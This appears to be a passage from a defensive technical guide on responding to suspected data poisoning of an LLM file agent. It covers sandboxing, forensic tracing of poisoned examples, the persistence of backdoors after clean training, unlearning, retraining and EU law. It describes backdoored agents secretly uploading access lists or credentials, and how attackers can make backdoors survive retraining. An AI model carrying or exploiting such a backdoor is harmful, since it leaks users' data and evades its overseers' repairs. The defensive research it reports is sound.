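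Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures can detect it. That is reasonable, since one efficient test is enough to rule out undetectability under their definition, but it does not help a defender who lacks the right test. Spectral signatures missed almost all of the poison in some of the image attacks described earlier. Poisoned data can therefore escape detection in practice even if it does not meet the mathematical definition.

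For its own fine-tuning, the company can have someone outside the training team supply the random numbers, as it would for the order of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a service ran the agreed training program correctly. These proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they help only if the customer already knows what program to run. Neither measure covers the downloaded base model, because its training finished before the company saw it. A clean scan of that model is some evidence that it lacks the backdoors the scanner can find, but the company still needs a reason to trust the publisher.

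## Responding when contamination is suspected

Suppose the company retrains the file agent on a new batch of vendor traces and teacher recordings. A week later, an employee asks the agent to count the files in a folder. The agent gives the right number, but the log shows that it also uploaded the folder's access list to an outside address. The cause could be a backdoor, an instruction hidden in a customer's file, or a software bug.

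The company should first limit what the agent may do, because this takes minutes and needs no diagnosis. It should then copy the data and checkpoints before anyone changes them, and look for the source of the contamination. After that, it should decide whether to repair or retrain the model, and test whether the fault is gone.

### Limiting what the agent may do

A poisoned model can take only the actions that the surrounding software permits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data out, whatever its weights contain.

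Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs. For example, an agent counting the files in a folder only needs permission to read that folder. Sandboxing means running the agent's commands in an isolated environment, such as a copy of the folder, so that the company can inspect the changes before applying them to the real files. For high-risk actions, such as deletions or uploads to a new address, the software can also require a person to review and confirm the exact command first.

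These limits apply to the agent's actions, so they work equally well whether the attacker typed the trigger, hid it in a file or never needed one. Software outside the model has to enforce them, because a poisoned agent can ignore an instruction not to delete anything. The agent's account also should not be able to change the backups, or the agent could destroy both the files and their backups.

Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens. Asking employees to confirm commands also takes up their attention. If the agent issues 20,000 commands a day and asks about each one, employees will soon approve them without reading. If it asks only about deletions and new addresses, and these make up 1% of commands, employees have 200 a day to read.

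The limits help less when the harm doesn't come from a forbidden action. If the agent wrongly tells an employee that the company no longer needs certain records, the employee deletes them with his own permissions. A script with a subtle security flaw can pass every check when the agent writes it and cause damage months later when someone else runs it. An agent can miscount files with only read permission. For these faults, the company has to review the agent's work or go back to the previous version.

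### Preserving the evidence

Before changing anything, the company should copy the current weights, all earlier checkpoints, the training data and the logs of data order, rewards and code. It should also save the full record of each bad run, including the files the agent opened, its stored notes and the descriptions of its tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis* stresses that a fault in the weights, in stored memory or in the surrounding software can produce the same actions but leave different evidence. Replacing the model would not remove a harmful note from the agent's memory, and restoring a contaminated backup could bring the fault back.

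The company can then replay the bad run with the previous version's weights to decide whether to examine the files or the new training data, as in the earlier comparison with a clean agent.

### Tracing a bad output to its training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a tool that starts from one wrong output and works back to the examples that caused it. For each training example, the tool estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model had not learned from it. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects, then makes a copy of the model forget one cluster by fine-tuning it to give every label equal probability on those examples. The cluster counts as innocent if

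$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \ge \ell(F^{-}(x_a), y_a)$$

where $x_a$ is the input that caused the fault, $y_a$ the wrong output, $F$ the original model, $F^-$ the copy and $\ell$ the loss. In other words, forgetting the cluster did not make the wrong output less likely. The tool discards the innocent cluster, divides the remaining examples again and stops when it can discard no more.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Tracing one fault took between two minutes and three and a half hours, with the longest search covering 2.6 million face images. Attempts to evade the tool lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

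Even this accuracy would not justify accusing someone over a single example. In the ImageNet test, about 128,000 of the 1.3 million images were poisoned, and at 99.1% precision the tool wrongly flagged roughly 1,150 clean images. Shan and colleagues tested only image and malware classifiers, and most of their backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the data. To use the tool on the file agent, the company would have to decide what it means to forget a fifty-step trace.

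Influence functions, the gradient estimates described in the section on screening, did much worse. On a set of small photographs, their precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned examples working as a group, with each contributing very little alone.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that included a backdoor. Of the 100 training examples each gradient method ranked highest, 2.5% to 9.8% were poisoned. For their method, RepT, the figure was at least 99.9%. RepT compares examples by the model's internal state just before the reply and by the change to that state that would make the reply's first token more likely. This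 suits an attack whose poisoned examples all begin their replies similarly, but a harmful command in the middle of a long trace may be harder to match.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows how much such rankings depend on what they measure. In one backdoor test, 15% of the examples in a gradient method's top-ranked 5% were poisoned when it used the loss on the whole response, and 32% when it used only the score of the answer. A random ranking gave 11%. A method that compared internal states averaged 35%, but with a standard deviation of 35 points over three training runs. The company should treat a high rank as a reason to read a trace. A stronger test is to remove the highest-ranked traces, retrain with the same settings and see whether the fault disappears.

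#### What an incomplete log rules out

All of these methods can attribute a behavior only to examples that the company still has. If someone overwrote the vendor's file after training, the search may find nothing or rank a harmless trace first. If the company has the data but has lost the record of where they came from, it can find the bad traces but not the other traces from the same source.

Shan and colleagues' tool also needs the exact input that caused the fault. For an agent, this includes the earlier steps, tool outputs and notes in its context as well as the user's request. Without a record of when each batch entered training, the company cannot tell which checkpoint came before the contamination. If the poison was in the base model's pretraining data, the company cannot search that data because it never had it.

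### Further training on clean data

The simplest repair is to keep training the agent on good examples, but this may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested further training on models with deliberate backdoors, including the switch from secure to insecure code described in the section on weights. The backdoors persisted after fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training may have taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

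Attempts to reproduce the 2024 finding with open Llama models have had mixed results. Some backdoors disappeared after ordinary clean training, some survived, and some disappeared and then returned as training continued. The 2024 finding is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails.

In a newer test on agents that fix software, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. As *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes, they then trained the models on 5,000 clean traces and then with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The ordinary backdoor worked every time before this clean training. The last two columns show a version that the attacker had trained further to make it persist.

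| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but what remained is still dangerous. If an agent uploads its credentials in 20% of triggered runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one upload in ten triggered runs is 89%. Reinforcement learning made little difference. Zhan and colleagues report increases in a second test, such as from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from only 100 trials, so the increases may be due to chance.

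To explain why some backdoors last, they estimate how one step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss:

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta \, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Here $L_b$ is the loss on triggered examples that end in the attacker's command, $g_b$ is its gradient, $g_c$ is the gradient on clean data and $\eta$ is the step size. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposite directions and has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles. The strengthened version started with a lower loss and gradients that conflicted less with clean training. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do, but not what data the developer would use.

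The models performed poorly, which makes the result less certain for current agents. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of benchmark tasks before the researchers added the ordinary backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that a developer would have noticed by comparing it with the original. The backdoors in *BadAgent* and in Hu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, persisted after clean training, which also suggests that clean training alone does not reliably remove backdoors.

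#### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A company that doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant its own backdoor and then train it away, hoping this also removes the attacker's. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on a tool-calling agent with 8 billion parameters in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They report that planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. However, their counts of the other outcomes total only 44, which would put the share erased nearer 62%.

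In 19 experiments, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted action, so the company should plant a harmless one. The researchers then trained the agent to ignore the known trigger and continue the user's task. This brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

This is the most encouraging result for a defender who does not know the trigger. But Huang and colleagues planted both backdoors themselves in a single base model and did not test the method against an attacker who had prepared for it. Signs of the old trigger also remained in the model's internal activity. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that removing one backdoor from Llama models with 8 billion parameters often removed others, but two backdoors of one type still worked almost every time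 after other types were removed.

### Unlearning the identified poison

Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. One method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by raising the loss on those examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this method to models that summarise text. Unlearning about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The procedure checks the model every ten steps and restores the last checkpoint if quality falls below 95% of its original level.

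Unlearning takes less compute than retraining, but it often fails to remove the poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method removed every kind of poison, and success on images did not predict success on text.

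Continuing to train on the clean data worked fairly well against a general loss of quality. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained from scratch. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Continued training usually failed against faults aimed at chosen inputs, including those planted with the gradient-matching method from *Witches' Brew*.

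Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves the weights far, and in a direction orthogonal to any update from clean data. They found support for both ideas in simple regression models. If the updates are also orthogonal in agents, the term $g_b \cdot g_c$ in the earlier formula is close to zero, and training on clean data barely changes the fault, however long the training lasts.

The best evidence that unlearning can work comes from *MUBox* (2025), in which most methods neutralised a backdoor in the same type of image classifier. The defender again knew every poisoned example. *MUBox* tested flipped labels and backdoors, which may be easier to remove than gradient-matched poison, and success again varied with the attack. So unlearning sometimes works, but the company cannot assume it will. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", still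 cites Pawelczyk and colleagues as evidence that existing methods often leave poisoned behaviour in place.

The company will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get much worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of them. But in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple image backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. It works by shrinking the weights that matter more to those examples than to the rest of the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues included it among the eight methods they tested on harder attacks. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

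### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Retraining is the most reliable repair if the company starts from weights that were never trained on the poisoned data and leaves all of that data out, though both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

Because developers shuffle their data, poison enters training early. If 100 of 5,000 traces are poisoned and the order is random, the first one appears at about position 50 on average. Almost every checkpoint from that stage is therefore contaminated, and the company has to go back to the one before the stage began. The cost is

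$$C = C_{\text{stage}} + C_{\text{later}}$$

where $C_{\text{stage}}$ is the cost of repeating the contaminated stage and $C_{\text{later}}$ that of repeating everything after it. The company cannot reuse the later stages, because they started from contaminated weights. It should also discard any traces that the contaminated agent generated.

Repeating fine-tuning on a few thousand traces may take little compute. Fine-tuning in *BadAgent* took only hours, so unlearning instead would have saved little time. Repeating a long reinforcement learning run takes far more compute. If the base model is contaminated, the company would have to switch to another one and repeat all its own training.

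Retraining fails if the company leaves too much poison in the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that when 1% of the data had been manipulated, removing 80% of the bad examples and retraining still did not remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster warn that the remaining poison puts the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 500 traces in the file agent's data and the company found 400, the remaining 100 would be as many as Boisvert and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor that nearly always worked. The company should therefore drop everything from the suspect source, including traces that look clean, and replace it with data from elsewhere.

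### Checking the repair

The company should repeat the triggered run many times with the repaired agent. If the harmful command never appears in 299 runs, the company can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1% of such runs. The company should also vary the wording, files and surrounding tasks, since the repair may suppress the command only in runs like those used for the repair. It should repeat these tests after each update because some backdoors have returned during further training.

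If nobody has found the trigger, the company cannot run these tests. It then has to keep the limits on the agent's actions and rely on having replaced the suspect data.

### The same agent with three kinds of fault

In the file agent case, the company has cut off outside network access and saved the evidence. The previous version does not make the upload when given the same files, so the cause is probably in the update.

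If all the uploads followed requests from one account, and each request contained the same odd phrase, the fault is probably active. If the requests came from several employees whose folders all held a file from the same customer, the trigger is probably in the environment. If the agent uploads the list in about a third of all runs, regardless of who asks or what the folder contains, there may be no trigger.

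| Step | Active fault | Environment-triggered fault | Untriggered fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Suspend the account and keep the network closed | Quarantine the customer's files and keep the network closed | Return to the previous version |
| Preserve | Save the exact requests and account logs | Save the files and any notes the agent made from them | Save test scores and checkpoints from each training stage |
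| Find the source | Search the traces for the phrase, then trace the upload | Remove one file at a time to isolate the trigger, then trace the upload | Compare results by subject and supplier, then train a copy on trusted data |
| Repair | Drop the whole source and retrain from before the stage began | Do the same, and delete the notes | Replace the source and retrain, or try further clean training if that costs too much |
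| Verify | Repeat the phrase in 299 varied runs | Test the file in new folders and over several sessions | Compare about 1,800 runs of each version |

Suspending the account is not enough in the active case, because someone else may know the phrase. In the environment-triggered case, the same words may occur in other customers' files, so the company should not reopen the network just because it quarantined one file. An untriggered fault may be the vendor's honest mistake, as with the archive traces discussed earlier, so the company should replace the traces without assuming an attack.

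### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, and to resolve and control its effects. The Act does not require a particular filter or repair.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only tidies folders would probably not count as high-risk, but one that sorts job applications might.
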